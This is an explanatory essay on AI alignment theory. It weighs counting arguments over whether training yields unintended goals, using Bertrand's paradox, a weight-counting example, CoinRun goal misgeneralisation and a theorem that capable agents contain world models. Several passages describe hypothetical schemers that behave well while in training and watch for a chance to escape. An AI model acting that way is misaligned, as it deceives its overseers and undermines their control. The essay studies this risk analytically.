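Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Networks can therefore express solutions that generalise badly, often with weights close to the ones ordinary training finds, but ordinary training avoids them.

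Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we know of no reason to favour any. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It is undefined until we specify how to choose the chord. Similarly, the probability that a trained AI has a particular goal depends on the process that produces the goal.

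### Counting weights instead of functions

Several commenters argued that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights instead of functions. Far more settings may produce a simple function than a complicated one, as in the earlier argument about volume.

The single unit from 1943 is small enough to check this by hand. If it has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and its two weights and its constant are each −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Suppose the training data contain the inputs 00, 10 and 01, all labelled 1. Two functions fit these data. One always outputs 1, and the other outputs 0 on the unseen input 11. Counting functions gives even odds, but counting settings gives odds of 12 to 1 in favour of the constant function, because 12 of the 27 settings compute it and only one computes the other.

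Larger networks show a similar pattern. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) notes that, among deep networks with randomly drawn weights, those that fit the training data often generalise well. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) notes that random networks can be biased towards constant outputs, as the single unit is. A count over weights therefore need not predict that networks memorise, so the parody does not refute every counting argument.

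But a count over weights depends on how we draw them. If the unit's weights and constant can only be −1 or 1, the odds fall from 12:1 to 3:1. We could instead draw the weights from the distribution that training uses for its starting weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) develops a method for estimating how likely a network drawn from that distribution is to behave almost exactly like a given trained network, and applies it to a small language model. Even this estimate would not give the probability that training produces a network that behaves that way, as the case of parity shows.

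### The premise that both sides need

A weighted count can work in principle, because we calculate any probability by adding up the weights of all the ways something can happen. One commenter asked what the counting then contributes. The number of alternatives matters little once some are much more probable than others. For example, if a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly all possible guesses about the bias are wrong.

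The conclusion that training will probably produce an unintended goal requires the premise that, among networks that do well in training, μ gives most of its weight to networks with such goals. Another commenter defended this premise, saying that unintended generalisations vastly outweigh intended ones under every reasonable measure they had tried. The reply was that this argument would also seem to rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants, which work because generalisation often goes the way developers want.

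That reply shows that μ is nothing like a uniform count of functions, and the CoinRun result with 2% random levels is further evidence of this. An enormous number of policies fit those training levels and do something bizarre elsewhere, but the agents mostly learned to go to the coin. However, good generalisation to new data of the kind seen in training cannot establish the optimistic premise that μ favours the intended goal. The agents that ran past the coin had generalised very well to new levels like their training levels, where going right and going to the coin are the same thing.

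Schemers are even harder to rule out by adding training data, because an AI that wanted paperclips and knew it was in training would also go to the coin in the randomised levels. A commenter who made this point added that the CoinRun agents are far from capable of such behaviour, so evidence from them may not transfer.

Carlsmith considers whether training might favour scheming because so many goals lead to it that training could choose a very simple one. But a capable model has to represent concepts like honesty anyway, and Carlsmith roughly calculates that each takes up at most a millionth of a large model's capacity, so a simpler goal probably saves little. A schemer also has to use computation to work out how to behave and to watch for a chance to escape, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Belrose and Pope argue that training favours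 functions whose output changes little when the input does, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues. These are the right kind of arguments, but nobody has used them to estimate μ. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, against Carlsmith's 25%, even though both sides can agree completely about which goals a network could represent.

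*Counting arguments in AI safety* compares the pessimistic case to a count of DNA sequences. It claims that hardly any of the sequences that would make an organism as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution produced legs. The example is evidence against relying on a count alone, but there was a reason for evolution to favour legs. Someone still has to show that there is a comparable reason for training to favour the goals we want.

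Belrose and Pope also object that an AI's goals are only a way of describing its behaviour, so there is no hidden goal for training to get wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, and they reply that the frog need only behave well in the situations it is likely to meet. This may be the right way to talk about goals, but it doesn't solve the practical problem of predicting where the agent will go when the coin moves.

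### A theorem about every capable agent

Universal approximation guarantees that some weights produce a given behaviour. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that every agent with a certain level of ability, however it was built, must contain a model of its environment, and that an investigator can recover this model from the agent's choices.

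The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and does not choose at random.
- The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the depot, then the customer", or a choice between several sequences.
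- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The investigator can then compute an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and about 0.007 for n = 10,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it fails often.

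In the proof, an investigator offers the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door in a delivery robot's town opens on 70% of pushes. The investigator gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right first and then have it open more than k times. The turn doesn't affect the door, but it commits the robot to one alternative. For k = 6, turning right is better, with a 65% chance of success. For k = 7, turning left is better, with a 62% chance. A robot that always takes the better bet switches from right to left between these two values, so the investigator learns, without looking inside the robot, that the door opens about seven times in ten.

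Agents that only care about the next state are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be recovered from its choices. The theorem's requirements can be looser in practice. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the agents broke the last assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered models still had a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. Its proof also requires the agent to be competent at far fewer goals than the original.

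The condition on moving between states is harder to satisfy outside a simulation, since a robot that breaks a vase cannot return to the state in which the vase was whole. The theorem also applies only to agents that already have the required range of abilities, and it does not establish that training produces such agents.

### A model without a search or a goal

The theorem shows that an agent that meets its assumptions can't be relying only on reflexes that carry no information about how its environment works. This is stronger than anything that follows from universal approximation. But Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains a model of the environment, not that the agent uses it to plan.

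Suppose the robot chose its actions from a lookup table that listed the best action for every goal and every history of events it could encounter. It would take the same bets about the door, and the investigator would recover the same 70%, but the robot would not compare routes when it acted. For most real tasks, an agent would need something more compact than a table, but as with the maze, that need not be a search.

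The theorem implies even less about any goals the agent might have of its own. The agent it describes receives its goals from outside and must be good at all of them, including ones that conflict. The theorem does not cover what the agent would do without instructions, or whether it would keep following them in unfamiliar conditions. The CoinRun agents do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because they take no goal as input and learned to do only one thing.

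*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent must have learned how its environment works if it stays capable when that environment changes. The paper then shows that ambiguous training can leave the agent's goal undetermined. For example, an agent could know exactly where the coin is and how to reach it, but still run past it.
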